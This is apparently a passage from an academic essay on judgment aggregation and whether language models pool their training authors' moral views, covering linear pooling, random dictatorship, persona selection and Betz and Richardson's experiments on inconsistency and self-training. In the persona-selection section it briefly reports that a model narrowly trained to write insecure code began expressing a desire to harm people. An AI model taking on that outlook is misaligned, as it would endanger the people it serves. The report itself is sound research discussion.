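The classic theorem assumes that the group assigns a probability to every logical combination of the events. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017) extends it to smaller agendas, including the lying agenda, which has three propositions that conflict only when taken together. On this agenda, linear pooling is the only method that meets the theorem's conditions under a stronger unanimity condition. Roughly, if every member's probabilities are compatible with certainty of one thing given another, the group's probabilities must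 be too.

For yes-or-no judgments, the same conditions allow only dictatorships. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of people's judgments, and an average of ones and zeros usually falls between 0 and 1, which isn't a yes or a no. The average is always 1 or 0 only if one person has all the weight.

### What linear pooling loses

Linear pooling doesn't preserve judgments of probabilistic independence. Two events are independent if the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities. P and Q are trivially independent for each of the 100 authors, who are certain about both. In the pool, however, the probability that both are true is 0.34, while the product of 0.67 and 0.67 is about 0.45. In the pool, P is therefore evidence against Q, although it isn't for any author. Dietrich and List don't think this is a strong objection to linear pooling in particular, since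 geometric pooling, the main alternative, has the same defect. They also doubt that independence is worth preserving when it is accidental and doesn't reflect the causal structure of the world.

A more serious loss is that the average depends on whether people learn something before or after their probabilities are pooled. Suppose one author gives P a probability of 0.9 and Q a probability of 0.9 if P is true, while another gives 0.1 for each. Both then learn that P is true. If they update first and pool afterwards, their probabilities for Q are 0.9 and 0.1, and the average is 0.5. If they pool first, P has a probability of 0.5 and "P and Q" has 0.41, so the pooled probability of Q given P is 0.82. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) credits this objection to Dalkey. Geometric pooling, which multiplies people's probabilities for each possible state and takes a root, gives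 0.5 either way. But it can't handle the 100 authors as described, because at least one of them gives each possible state a probability of zero, so all the products are zero.

A language model resembles two authors who pool their opinions before learning that P is true. When a text asserts P, the model gives more weight to the kind of author who would assert it, and predicts Q accordingly. This is the right way to guess what the writer will say next, but a poor way to work out what the two authors should jointly think about Q once they know P is true, because it gives too much weight to the author who expected P.

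Linear pooling also ignores that people may have different evidence for the same view. If three climate experts each have separate evidence that makes them 90% sure of something, the group should be more than 90% sure, but linear pooling leaves it at 90%. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way to track the truth. So even a model that learned vote ratios perfectly would have learned how popular each moral view is in its training text, which is an imperfect guide to which view the writers' combined reasons support.

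The pooled probabilities are coherent only if the authors are coherent and each has the same weight on every question. The second condition fails when authors are silent on some questions. Suppose everyone writes about the verdict, C, but authors who reject a premise don't mention it. Every essay that takes a position on P or Q then accepts it, so a model asked about each statement separately learns probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.34 for P, Q and C. But if P and Q are certain, C must be too. An author who doesn't mention a premise has no weight on it but full weight on the verdict, and the pooling theorem doesn't allow weights to vary this way. Since authors are silent on most questions, the coherent result of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.34 is probably the exception.

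### When the result is an answer

Users usually want an answer rather than a probability. Suppose they ask about P, Q and C in three separate conversations, and the developers have set the model to always give its likeliest answer. It says yes to P, yes to Q and no to C. This amounts to majority voting, and it produces the same inconsistent set however often they repeat the questions. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) studies in general how a group's credences can be turned into yes-or-no beliefs, and finds that impossibility results arise again for certain agendas.

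Models often pick an answer at random, according to the probabilities they assign, instead of giving the most likely one. How this affects consistency depends on whether the three answers come from one draw or three. The table shows how often each combination of answers would occur in the lying example.

| P | Q | C | Consistent? | One author drawn for all three | New author drawn each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
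| accept | accept | accept | yes | 34% | 15.3% |
| accept | reject | reject | yes | 33% | 14.6% |
| reject | accept | reject | yes | 33% | 14.6% |
| reject | reject | reject | yes | 0% | 7.2% |
| accept | accept | reject | no | 0% | 29.6% |
| accept | reject | accept | no | 0% | 7.5% |
| reject | accept | accept | no | 0% | 7.5% |
| reject | reject | accept | no | 0% | 3.7% |

If one author supplies all three answers, the answers are always consistent. If a new author supplies each answer, about 48% of the combinations are inconsistent, and the most common combination of all is the inconsistent one that majority voting produces. Another 7% are consistent but reject both premises, which none of the 100 authors does.

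An ideal model that answers all three questions in one text will behave as if it had drawn a single author at random, although it never picks one in advance. It accepts P with probability 0.67. Of the 67 authors who accept P, 34 also accept Q, so it accepts Q with probability 34/67, or about 51%. All 34 of those accept C, so it accepts C for certain. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.34, the share of authors who accept all three. This doesn't hold when the questions are asked in separate conversations, because the later answers no longer depend on the earlier ones.

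Kang and colleagues describe the same effect in simulated people. Two runs of a model given the same few traits are likely to add further traits that conflict. They don't regard this as an error, since the short description fits many people and each run has picked out a different subset of them. Their remedy is to add the new traits to the context before asking anything else.

Choosing one person at random and adopting their views is a *random dictatorship*. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't cover it, because their aggregation rules return only one judgment set for each profile and a random dictatorship can return different ones. It still meets a version of each of their conditions, since it works for every profile, gives each person an equal chance of being chosen, and accepts each proposition with a probability equal to the share of people who accept it. Every set it returns is rational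 because some person holds it.

Work on preferences has also viewed models this way. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats the model's probabilities over responses as the output of a probabilistic social choice function, which takes people's preferences and returns a lottery over responses. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying the answer to a controversial question may be fairer than always giving the same one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* calls a model "distributionally pluralistic" if it gives each answer as often as some chosen population does, and warns that such a model will also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

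*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that random dictatorship is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their views, but that in the worst case it can be arbitrarily bad for overall welfare. The paper also finds that a model trained on many people's labels has the same effect as sampling a labeller for each query and following that person's choice. Because a new labeller is drawn for each query, the right-hand column of the table is the better guide to such a model's answers in separate conversations.

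I would therefore not rely much on random dictatorship to avoid inconsistent judgments. It works within a conversation if the model has learned which views go together, but someone who asks about the premises in one conversation and the verdict in another may get inconsistent answers. Even a perfectly consistent lottery gives the user the opinion of one author out of 100, who may be in the minority, with no indication that the next user may hear the opposite.

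### Many voices and no result

A rival view is that pretraining stores the whole profile as a collection of voices without aggregating them, and that the question of a collective judgment arises only when something selects one of those voices.

Andreas illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. Three types of author each write a third of its articles. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two sets contradict each other. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no labels showing who wrote them. Of the articles the model then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal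 state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for A-type articles, the model produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

This model learned contradictory text without merging it into one contradictory view. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a language model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs to have, as a whole, a belief about any proposition. In his account, only the individual agents it models in a given context have beliefs.

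Andreas cites similar evidence from real text, an experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews. The reviewers contradicted one another about which products were good, but most individual reviews were coherent. A single unit inside the model indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing its value controlled whether the model wrote positive or negative reviews.

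*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to someone who plays twenty questions without choosing an object. Each answer has to fit the earlier ones, so the set of possible objects shrinks. In the lying example, all 100 authors are possible at the start, 67 once P is accepted in the text, and 34 once Q is accepted as well.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to finished assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. Part of their evidence is that narrow training can have broad effects, as when a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. On their account, the training favoured the kind of character who would write such code, and that character's other traits came along. If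 this is right, post-training shifts weight between whole outlooks more than it adjusts individual statements. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete their account is.

If pretraining only stores the profile of individual judgments, it can't violate any of the theorem's conditions, because the judgments are aggregated only when a voice is selected. Any violation would have to occur in that selection. Selecting one author's outlook would keep the answers consistent but violate anonymity.

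A model can store the profile only if the text reveals it. Each of Andreas's articles contained ten propositions by one author, which was enough for the model to learn which beliefs go together. If each article had contained a single proposition, the model could have learned only how common each one was. Real moral writing lies between these extremes. Some essays on the murderer at the door argue from premises to verdict, but much of what people write online gives a verdict without reasons or comments on one consideration in passing. Whether a large model keeps linked moral statements together is therefore an empirical question, and an experiment with a synthetic society of authors tests it directly.

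### Text without testimony, and answers without beliefs

Voters in a court say what they think about the case, but people who write training text often don't say what they think. A novelist writes lines for the murderer, a student defends a position for practice, and a bored commenter says something outrageous. Andreas acknowledges that some training text has no intention behind it and that some was generated by automated processes. Even sincere authors leave out what they think is obvious. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) distinguishes the expected frequency of a sentence in a body of text, which is a model's training target, from the probability that the sentence is true.

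A text may express a moral position its author doesn't hold, which is a good objection to saying that a model has pooled humanity's moral beliefs. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with judgment aggregation, which requires only that each voter supply a set of accepted propositions. The position a text expresses can count as the vote, whether or not its author believes it. These positions may be less consistent than the authors' real ones, since a novel can contain several moralities, but the impossibility result still holds when voters are allowed to be inconsistent.

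Andreas holds that a model as a whole has no beliefs, but its output can still count as a collective judgment set, and so can be inconsistent, because a group judgment needn't be anyone's belief. *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello 2017) uses List's distinction between aggregate attitudes, which a group has by virtue of some procedure such as majority voting, and corporate attitudes, which require the group to be an agent in its own right. Three smoke detectors wired to sound an alarm when most of them detect smoke have an aggregate attitude in this sense, and we needn't suppose that they form a mind. In the same way, a model's answers can be an aggregate attitude of the people whose judgments it was trained on.

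This reply makes the comparison possible but weakens the demand for consistency, because nobody calls an opinion poll irrational when its majorities contradict one another. Porello notes that a group must be consistent to be treated as an agent. The demand applies to a language model because people consult it as they would a single adviser. If its answers are inconsistent, someone who relies on its answers about the premises will draw a conclusion that the model would reject if asked. Marks and colleagues give another reason to hold the Assistant to this standard, because they think it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and values to the character even if one wouldn't ascribe them to the underlying model.

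## Whether moral judgments are linked tightly enough for the theorem

A model's answers can contradict one another only if the questions are connected. Every combination of yes and no answers about eating meat, assisted dying and lying to murderers is consistent. The lying example produces a contradiction only because all 100 authors accept that lying is permissible exactly when P and Q both hold. Philosophers have several reasons to doubt that moral considerations determine verdicts in this way.

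### Three statements that cannot all be true

Majority voting among an odd number of people always gives consistent judgments unless the agenda has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, meaning an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if any member is dropped. P, Q, the linking rule and not-C form such a set. Not-P, not-Q, the linking rule and C are inconsistent but not minimally so because, as in Mongin's version of the contract case, not-Q and the rule exclude C on their own.

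Applying a general principle to a case produces a set of this kind. Take three statements:

- Lying is always wrong.
- Telling the murderer that your friend is out is lying.
- Telling him so is wrong.

Suppose one person accepts the principle that lying is always wrong, that a particular answer given under threat is a lie, and that the answer is wrong. A second accepts the principle but thinks that an answer given under threat is not a lie, and sees nothing else wrong with it. A third thinks that it is a lie, but that lying is sometimes right and is right here. Each person is consistent, but the majority judgments are not, since two people accept the principle, two accept that the answer is a lie, and two deny that it is wrong. The example needs no "exactly when" rule, because the principle is only that lies are wrong, and other acts may be wrong too.

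Moral comparisons are linked even without a principle. If "better than" can't be circular, then "lying is better than silence", "silence is better than telling the truth" and "telling the truth is better than lying" form a minimally inconsistent set.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *The aggregation of propositional attitudes*, keep universal domain, collective rationality and independence, and add a condition called implication preservation. It requires that if everyone's views are compatible with "if A, then B", the group's views are too. They show that if an agenda has even one minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, only dictatorships meet all four conditions for yes-or-no judgments.

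Implication preservation excludes the rule that accepts P, Q or C only if every author does. None of the 100 authors rejects both premises, so all their views are compatible with "if P is false, Q is true". But the rule, as before, makes the group reject both premises.

### Disagreement about the linking rule

In real disputes, people also disagree about whether P and Q settle the question. An author who rejects the linking rule can consistently accept P and Q but reject C, and it seems a majority can too.

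The usual reply is to put the rule on the agenda, as the climate experts did with theirs. Let L be the statement that lying is permissible exactly when P and Q both hold. Suppose that 34 authors accept P and Q but think, roughly as Kant did, that a lie wrongs humanity in general, whoever hears it, so they reject L and C. The other authors accept L, but half of them reject P and the other half reject Q, so they all reject C.

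| | P | Q | L | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 authors | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| 33 authors | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| 33 authors | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| Number accepting | 67 | 67 | 66 | 0 |
| Majority | accept | accept | accept | reject |

Each author is consistent, but the majority accepts P, Q and L, which together entail C, and nobody accepts C. If everyone agrees on the rule, this can happen only with at least three premises, as in the workers' vote on the pay sacrifice. Here the rule L is disputed, so it acts as a third premise alongside P and Q.

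How widely this reply applies depends on what "if" means. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so anyone who denies it must accept A. *The possibility of judgment aggregation on agendas with subjunctive implications* (Dietrich 2010) argues that this misrepresents most real conditionals. A member of a central bank's board can deny that growth would bring inflation without expecting any growth. Likewise, an author can deny L, understood as a claim about what would make lying permissible, without taking any position on P, Q or C.

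Dietrich calls this the subjunctive reading and proves that, under it, a group voting on each proposition separately can always reach consistent judgments on many agendas made up of simple statements and links between them, if it chooses suitable thresholds. Requiring every author to accept a statement is one such threshold, although that rule failed earlier once the link was on the agenda. On the subjunctive reading, the group can consistently reject P, Q, C and L together. If it accepts P, Q and L, every author accepts all three and therefore C, so the group accepts C too.

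This removes only part of the problem. Majority voting still fails in the table, since P, Q and L entail C on either reading. Thresholds like these also violate systematicity, so List and Pettit's theorem still applies. But the later result that independence and respect for unanimity are enough to force a dictatorship no longer applies to these agendas. Dietrich adds that the escape may fail for more complicated links, such as those containing "or". Moral rules often have this form, as in "an act is wrong if it harms or deceives someone".

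### Weighing

Many philosophers think that moral considerations count for or against an act without settling the verdict. For example, a lie might save a life, which is a reason to tell it, but it also deceives someone, which is a reason not to. The verdict depends on the balance of these reasons. If so, P and Q support C but don't entail it, and a majority that accepts P and Q but rejects C may think that something else matters more.

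The standard theory also assumes that a conclusion that follows from some statements still follows when more are added. Mongin notes that this excludes inductive logics. Weighing moral reasons doesn't fit this assumption either, since a good argument for lying to protect a friend can fail when we learn that the friend has already left the house.

The objection succeeds if the agenda contains only the considerations and the verdict. But people who weigh considerations also have views about how much each one counts, which help determine their verdicts. Let N be the claim that nothing in this case outweighs P and Q taken together. P, Q and N do entail C, and the authors who think that a lie wrongs humanity reject N. Replacing L with N leaves the table unchanged, so the inconsistency returns when someone also asks the group about the weights.

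A case from Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, shows how much the weighing matters. A social media company must decide whether to censor a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Censoring it gets a plus for protecting children and a minus for suppressing a historical document. Leaving it up gets a minus for the child, a plus for public access and a plus for history. The same marks can lead to quite different results:

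- If the company counts the pluses, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one.
- If it uses only the most decisive mark for each option, and takes that to be history for censoring and the child for leaving the photograph up, both get a minus and they tie.
- If an option needs two pluses to be permissible, only leaving the photograph up is permissible.
- If a single minus rules an option out, neither option is permissible.

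Baum and Slavkovik divide a machine's moral choice into three stages. In *moral evaluation*, the machine identifies the considerations that matter in the context and uses them to compare the options. In *moral assessment*, it sorts the options into categories such as permissible, forbidden and obligatory. In *moral decision*, it selects one of the permissible options and carries it out.

They also distinguish three kinds of aggregation. *Value aggregation* combines the considerations that bear on an option. *Uncertainty aggregation* averages an option's value over the possible situations and moral outlooks, weighting each by its probability. *Social aggregation* combines the views of different people. The company could use any of these, by weighing dignity against history, allowing for doubt about who will see the post, or asking its users what they think.

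Developers often turn to social aggregation because they can't agree on how to weigh the considerations themselves. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral choices into decisions about voters and procedures, which a trained model can hide. Moving the choices may still help, since people who disagree about lying might agree on a fair way to settle their disagreement. But aggregation doesn't avoid weighing, because each person consulted has already weighed the considerations, perhaps differently.

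Combining the weights is no easier than combining the verdicts. Suppose three people score the harm the lie prevents and the wrong it does on a scale from 0 to 10, and each permits the lie if the harm scores higher. One person scores the harm 9 and the wrong 1, and the other two each score them 3 and 4. Two of the three forbid the lie, but the average scores are 5 and 3, so the same rule would permit it. If the first person had used a scale from 0 to 1, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would have expressed the same opinion, but the averages would have been 2.3 and 2.7, and the rule would have forbidden the lie.

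### How moral views differ from tastes

Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, doubts that moral views have strengths that could be put on the same scale for everyone. We do compare how much things matter to people's own lives, as when we say that Ron should spend his money on headache treatment because it would do more for him than a bigger television. But it would be strange to say that a law on factory farming would leave a believer in animal rights "morally better off" than a sceptic. We ordinarily say that one act is morally better than another, without saying that people get measurable amounts of moral satisfaction from it.

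Adler also notes that moral preferences have to be impartial, whereas the preferences that determine someone's well-being are self-interested. Someone may favour high taxes on moral grounds while expecting to lose money from them. If we treated that view as a taste, we would count high taxes as a benefit to that person.

Without strengths, we can only combine rankings, and Arrow's theorem causes trouble for that. Adler studies the problem for theories that identify moral facts with what a community of well-informed, rational and impartial advisers would prefer. Suppose the advisers could rank three or more options, such as lying, telling the truth and staying silent, in any order. The problem then arises if each adviser counts equally, the moral ranking respects their unanimous views, and the ranking of any two options depends only on how the advisers rank those two.

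Adler proves that only one rule meets these conditions, the *Unanimity Rule*. Under this rule, one option is morally at least as good as another exactly when every adviser ranks it at least as high. If one adviser prefers lying and another prefers telling the truth, neither option is better, nor are they equally good. The rule avoids Arrow's impossibility by leaving some pairs of options unranked. Adler concedes that it may leave too many unranked, which would be a reason to let the ranking of two options depend on how advisers rank the others.

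Adler treats this as a problem about preferences rather than judgments, because on these theories the advisers' preferences make moral claims true. But people who write about lying rarely rank all the options. They mostly make claims about what is right or wrong, which judgment aggregation describes more directly.

George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, look for compromises between people who rank moral considerations in different orders. They discuss a choice like those in the Moral Machine Experiment, which asked people whom to save in a car accident. One group has one adult and four children, and the other has two adults, three children and three dogs. Someone who puts children first would save the first group, and someone who puts adults first would save the second.

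George and Ozaki define a *middle ground* between conflicting views as a consistent set of statements, each of which follows from somebody's views and is compatible with every individual statement anyone has made. The set must also be as strong as these requirements allow. In this case, they suggest as a middle ground that saving the first group is at least as good as saving the second group without its dogs. They prove that a middle ground may not exist, and that there may be more than one. Any two that are not equivalent contradict each other, so people who want to compromise may still have to choose between compromises.

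### Particularism

Particularists, most prominently the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, deny that a consideration always counts in the same direction. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. If they are right, no general principle leads from considerations to verdicts, and exceptionless rules such as "lying is always wrong" are false.

Particularism removes links between cases but not within a case. A particularist who thinks that P and Q make this lie permissible, given everything else about the situation, accepts a link that holds for this situation, which is enough for the inconsistency in the table. Baum and Slavkovik likewise let the context determine which considerations matter, but they still have to combine the ones that do.

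The objection is stronger for judgments about different cases. If an author excuses a lie to a murderer but condemns a similar lie to a thief, a particularist needn't see a contradiction, because some detail may make the difference. A society of particularists would therefore have fewer linked judgments to combine. But most societies contain people who believe in principles, and one particularist among them doesn't prevent a conflict. In the example with the general principle, the person who thought that lying is sometimes right could have been a particularist.

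### Attitudes that are neither true nor false

Expressivists hold that "lying is wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and doesn't state a fact. Statements are inconsistent when they can't all be true, so the theorem might seem not to apply to attitudes.

The theorem needs only some standard for which combinations of attitudes are acceptable. Dietrich and List classify attitudes by whether they resemble beliefs or desires, and by whether they are yes-or-no, ranked or measured in degrees. Each kind has its own standard of coherence. For example, preferences are neither true nor false, but it is incoherent to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Dietrich and List's result about dictatorships covers preferences as well as judgments. Dietrich also points out that "accepting" a proposition can mean desiring it or considering it morally good.

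Attitudes that come in degrees are easier to combine, because averages of probabilities or utilities remain coherent. An expressivist who thinks disapproval comes in degrees could average people's disapproval of the lie, but would need the common scale that Adler doubts we have.

Expressivists face a harder question about how "if" can link attitudes. Someone can say "if lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong" without disapproving of lying, so it is unclear what attitude "lying is wrong" expresses there. This is the Frege–Geach problem. If expressivists can solve it, moral arguments are valid in the ordinary way, and people's attitudes are linked as the theorem requires. If they can't, the theorem may not apply to moral attitudes, but then it is also not inconsistent to accept that lying is wrong, accept the conditional, and deny that it is wrong to get your brother to lie.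 This is an unattractive way to avoid the theorem, and expressivists have worked for decades to solve the problem.

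## Evidence that pretraining pools opinions statement by statement

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, describe odd answers from Delphi, a model built to give moral judgments. According to Delphi, it is wrong to hurt a cat so that a dog can survive, wrong to hurt the dog so that the cat can survive, and wrong to let both die. If there are no other options and at least one must be permissible, these three answers contradict one another, although any two are compatible. Pooling can produce this pattern even when everyone is consistent. Suppose people fall into three equal camps, and each camp permits a different option and forbids the other two. Two thirds of the people then forbid each option.

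Delphi's answers don't show that pooling caused them, because a model that had merely learned to condemn any mention of hurting or dying would give the same answers. Telling whether pooling is responsible requires knowing what the people who wrote the training text believe, and nobody knows this for text from the web. Betz and Richardson avoided this problem by using text from invented writers whose beliefs they knew.

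### A society of artificial authors

The simulated authors write in a tiny artificial language that has only names for 200 items and two relations. Betz and Richardson suggest thinking of the items as tennis players, no two of the same height, and the relations as "is taller than" and "is shorter than". This is enough for a discursive dilemma, because "Ann is taller than Bea", "Bea is taller than Cleo" and "Cleo is taller than Ann" form a minimally inconsistent set, meaning that any two of them are consistent but all three together are not.

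Each author ranks some of the players by height and has no opinion about the rest. Betz and Richardson call a group of authors a society, and they varied three things about it:

- It had 5, 15 or 25 authors.
- The authors agreed from the start on how to rank none, a quarter, half or three quarters of the players.
- The authors could write down any comparison they believed, or only comparisons between players who were close together in their own ranking (fewer than 50 places apart).

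Betz and Richardson created 120 societies, five for each of the 24 set-ups. Authors who could compare only nearby players had to leave out more than half of what they might believe, although everything they left out followed from things they could write.

Each society produced 101,000 texts, with every author contributing equally. The authors wrote only what they believed, and each belief they could express was equally likely to appear. Their texts also contained short arguments, such as "Ann is taller than Bea, Bea is taller than Cleo, Ann is taller than Cleo". The set-up therefore gives each author one vote, whereas in the lying example this is only a simplifying assumption.

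Betz and Richardson then trained 120 small language models from scratch, each on one society's texts and without any English. The models used a design called T5 and were trained to fill in blanks in a text and to continue a text from its opening.

Betz and Richardson measured a model's degree of belief that Ann is taller than Bea by blanking out the relation between the two names and taking the probability the model gave to "is taller than". They tested each statement with no text before it. This resembles asking a chatbot about P, Q and C in separate conversations, where inconsistency is most likely.

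They compared these degrees of belief with the society's vote ratios. A statement's vote ratio is the average over all authors, where an author counts as 1 if they can express the statement, 0 if they can express its negation, and 0.5 if they can express neither. If 8 of 15 authors can express a statement, 4 can express its negation and 3 can express neither, the vote ratio is (8 + 1.5)/15, or about 0.63.

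### How closely the models followed the votes

The models' degrees of belief were close to the vote ratios for statements on which most authors could express a view. The match was best when the authors could compare only nearby players. Betz and Richardson argue that this is because such authors make fewer different statements and so repeat each one more often, which gives the model more examples of it to learn from.

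The match was much worse for statements on which many authors were silent, especially in small societies. The vote ratio formula probably accounts for some of this. If 2 of 15 authors accept a statement and the other 13 are silent, the vote ratio is 8.5/15, or about 0.57. But silent authors don't affect what a model learns about the statement, so a perfect predictor would give it a probability near 1. This may also partly explain why most of the models were overconfident, meaning their degrees of belief were generally nearer to 0 or 1 than the vote ratios. The exceptions, models trained on societies with many authors who strongly disagreed, were underconfident.

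Betz and Richardson also measured how often a model's beliefs about three players conflicted. The worst models broke about one in five of the constraints tested. A model whose degrees of belief were independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would break one in four. Models generally broke more constraints when their society's vote ratios also broke more, with a correlation of 0.54 across the 120 societies.

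Betz and Richardson conclude that the models are inconsistent because they pool judgments statement by statement, and say they see no alternative explanation. But a correlation of 0.54 leaves room for other explanations, since differences between societies account for only about 29% of the variation between models. Disagreement among authors could also raise both rates separately, by making the vote ratios conflict and by making the texts harder to learn from, which may make the model's beliefs noisier. Noise alone can break many constraints, as the random model shows. The correlation also compares overall rates, so it doesn't establish that a model contradicts itself about the same players as its society does.

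The close match on statements that most authors discuss is better evidence of pooling. It shows that the models learned something near the vote ratios where the texts gave them enough information. Such ratios can conflict with each other, as in the lying example.

### A strict test of consistency

The one-in-five figure depends on what counts as a conflict. Betz and Richardson count a conflict when three statements can't all be true and the two lowest degrees of belief in them add up to more than 1. This rule follows from a kind of fuzzy logic in which a conjunction is as credible as its less credible part.

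Probability theory sets a looser requirement. At most two of the three statements can be true, so their probabilities must add up to no more than 2. Three probabilities of two thirds add up to exactly 2, which is coherent, but Betz and Richardson count a violation because any two of them add up to 1.33.

Their test can also find a conflict where majority voting would produce none. If the degrees of belief are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, the two lowest add up to 1.1, which is a violation. A model that answered yes whenever its degree of belief was above one half would reject the first statement and accept the other two, which is consistent. On the constraints tested, the rates of contradictory answers and of incoherent probabilities can therefore be lower than one in five, but not higher.

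A 2023 companion paper by the same two researchers, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, uses a milder rule, which requires the degree of belief in a conclusion to be at least the product of the degrees of belief in its two premises. They note that this isn't a law of probability either. In the lying example, where P and Q each have 67 supporters out of 100, the three standards set different minimums for C.

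| Standard | Lowest acceptable degree of belief in C |
|---|---|
| Betz and Richardson's 2022 rule | 0.67 |
| Betz and Richardson's 2023 rule | 0.45 |
| Probability theory | 0.34 |

Linear pooling gives C exactly 0.34, so it satisfies probability theory and fails both of Betz and Richardson's rules.

In the 60 societies whose authors could write down everything they believed, the vote ratios for three such statements cannot break the limit set by probability theory. In the other 60, an author might be able to write that Ann is taller than Bea and that Bea is taller than Cleo, but not that Ann is taller than Cleo. This author counts as 1 for each of the first two statements and 0.5 for "Cleo is taller than Ann", a total of 2.5. If enough authors are in this position, the vote ratios themselves become incoherent because of unexpressed beliefs rather than disagreement.

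### Training a model on its own inferences

In the second half of the 2022 experiments, Betz and Richardson tried to remove the inconsistencies. They gave each model some statements it already considered likely and had it continue the text. They kept sentences from the longer texts to which the model had assigned the highest scores, blanked out the relations, and trained the model to fill them in. They repeated this 600 times, with four runs for each model.

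This greatly reduced the violations. For models trained on societies of 15 authors with diverse views and limited expression, the violation rate fell from roughly 15% to under 4%, and the remaining violations were milder. When Betz and Richardson repeated the procedure with texts from the original authors instead of the model's own, they saw no comparable improvement.

The difference probably comes from how the model continues a text. Suppose a model gives high probabilities to "Ann is taller than Bea" and "Bea is taller than Cleo" but a low one to "Ann is taller than Cleo". If it starts a text with the first two statements, it is likely to continue with the third, because its training texts contain many arguments of that form. Training on the third statement by itself then raises the probability the model gives it without the first two. The original texts contain such arguments too, but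 they express all the writers' views equally, so more training on them should move the model's probabilities back towards the vote ratios.

Betz and Richardson found signs of this mechanism in the texts the models wrote. Most sentences had no logical connection to the earlier ones, but sentences that followed from what came before were far more common than ones that contradicted it. The models also wrote some sentences to which they gave a low probability when asked directly, and their degrees of belief in such sentences rose during training.

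The models' degrees of belief changed quickly at first and then settled, and they moved furthest from their starting point in the models trained on the most diverse societies. In the overconfident models, they moved sharply towards one half at the start but then gradually moved away from it, sometimes ending further from it than the vote ratios were, so the gain in consistency didn't come from the models becoming noncommittal.

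Betz and Richardson compare this process to *reflective equilibrium*, a method that Nelson Goodman and John Rawls proposed, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until they fit together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops a more general theory of this kind and connects reflective equilibrium with greater accuracy and truthfulness in large language models. This result is useful for factual questions but harder to apply to moral ones, because people disagree about what an accurate moral answer would be. The models in the 2022 study had no true ranking to discover, so self-training could make them more consistent but not more correct. It also moved them away from the vote ratios that had made their beliefs representative of the authors.

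### Premises in the same text

The 2023 paper tested whether the models' degrees of belief followed probability theory. Betz and Richardson trained 60 new models, each on texts by 15 authors, and asked them about statements both alone and after other statements. Some of the models again broke more than 15% of the transitivity constraints, even under the milder rule. Self-training again reduced the rate.

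The pretrained models also failed in ways that ordinary pooling doesn't explain. According to probability theory, the order in which someone learns two facts shouldn't affect what they conclude, and the probability of "P and Q" should be the same whether one works it out starting with P or with Q. The models did poorly on both tests, although they did satisfy the simpler requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A perfect record of 15 consistent authors, all with a view on every question, would pass all of these tests, so the failures must come from something else, such as imperfect learning or authors who are silent on some questions. These could also have caused some of the conflicts in the 2022 study.

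Another result from 2023 is that the models usually gave a conclusion a probability near 1 when a text stated its two premises. The exceptions were mostly conclusions that they gave almost no probability without the premises. So a model can follow the links between statements within a text and still give conflicting answers when asked about each statement separately. It may keep different authors' views separate while it writes, as the model trained on Andreas's toy encyclopedia did, and still blend them when a question gives no hint of who is speaking.

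In the last part of the study, Betz and Richardson introduced a statement that contradicted something all 15 authors had agreed on. Models that kept training on their own texts gradually accepted the new statement and adjusted related beliefs, though not exactly as probability theory requires. When they instead trained the models on the new statement together with the models' earlier beliefs, violations of transitivity more than quadrupled. Training on the new statement alone also made the models much less consistent. Correcting one of a model's opinions without also changing the opinions linked to it may therefore create new contradictions.

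### From tennis players to moral claims

Betz and Richardson say they have not shown that the inconsistencies of large models trained on natural language come from pooling. They make a stronger claim in *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary on the website of their research group, DebateLab@KIT. There they write that their experiments confirm that language models acquire their initial judgments by pooling. The papers do not support this stronger claim.

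The logic of their language carries over to moral comparisons if those comparisons can't be circular, so the societies could equally have been ranking 200 acts. But the language has no principles, conditionals, or verdicts that rest on several kinds of reasons, as in the lying example.

Natural language also gives a model more clues about who is writing. Betz and Richardson's artificial authors all wrote in the same style, so only the content of a text could identify its author. On the web, the wording of a question makes some authors more likely than others, so a model's answers may never reflect the average over all authors. This could make a large model's answers more consistent than those of Betz and Richardson's models if all the questions are worded in the same way, and less consistent if they aren't.

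### Does frequency decide?

Other studies have tested whether models follow the frequency of competing claims, though not moral claims. Betz and Richardson cite a 2020 study by Nora Kassner and colleagues, which also used artificial text and found that how often a fact appeared in the training text strongly affected what a model learned.

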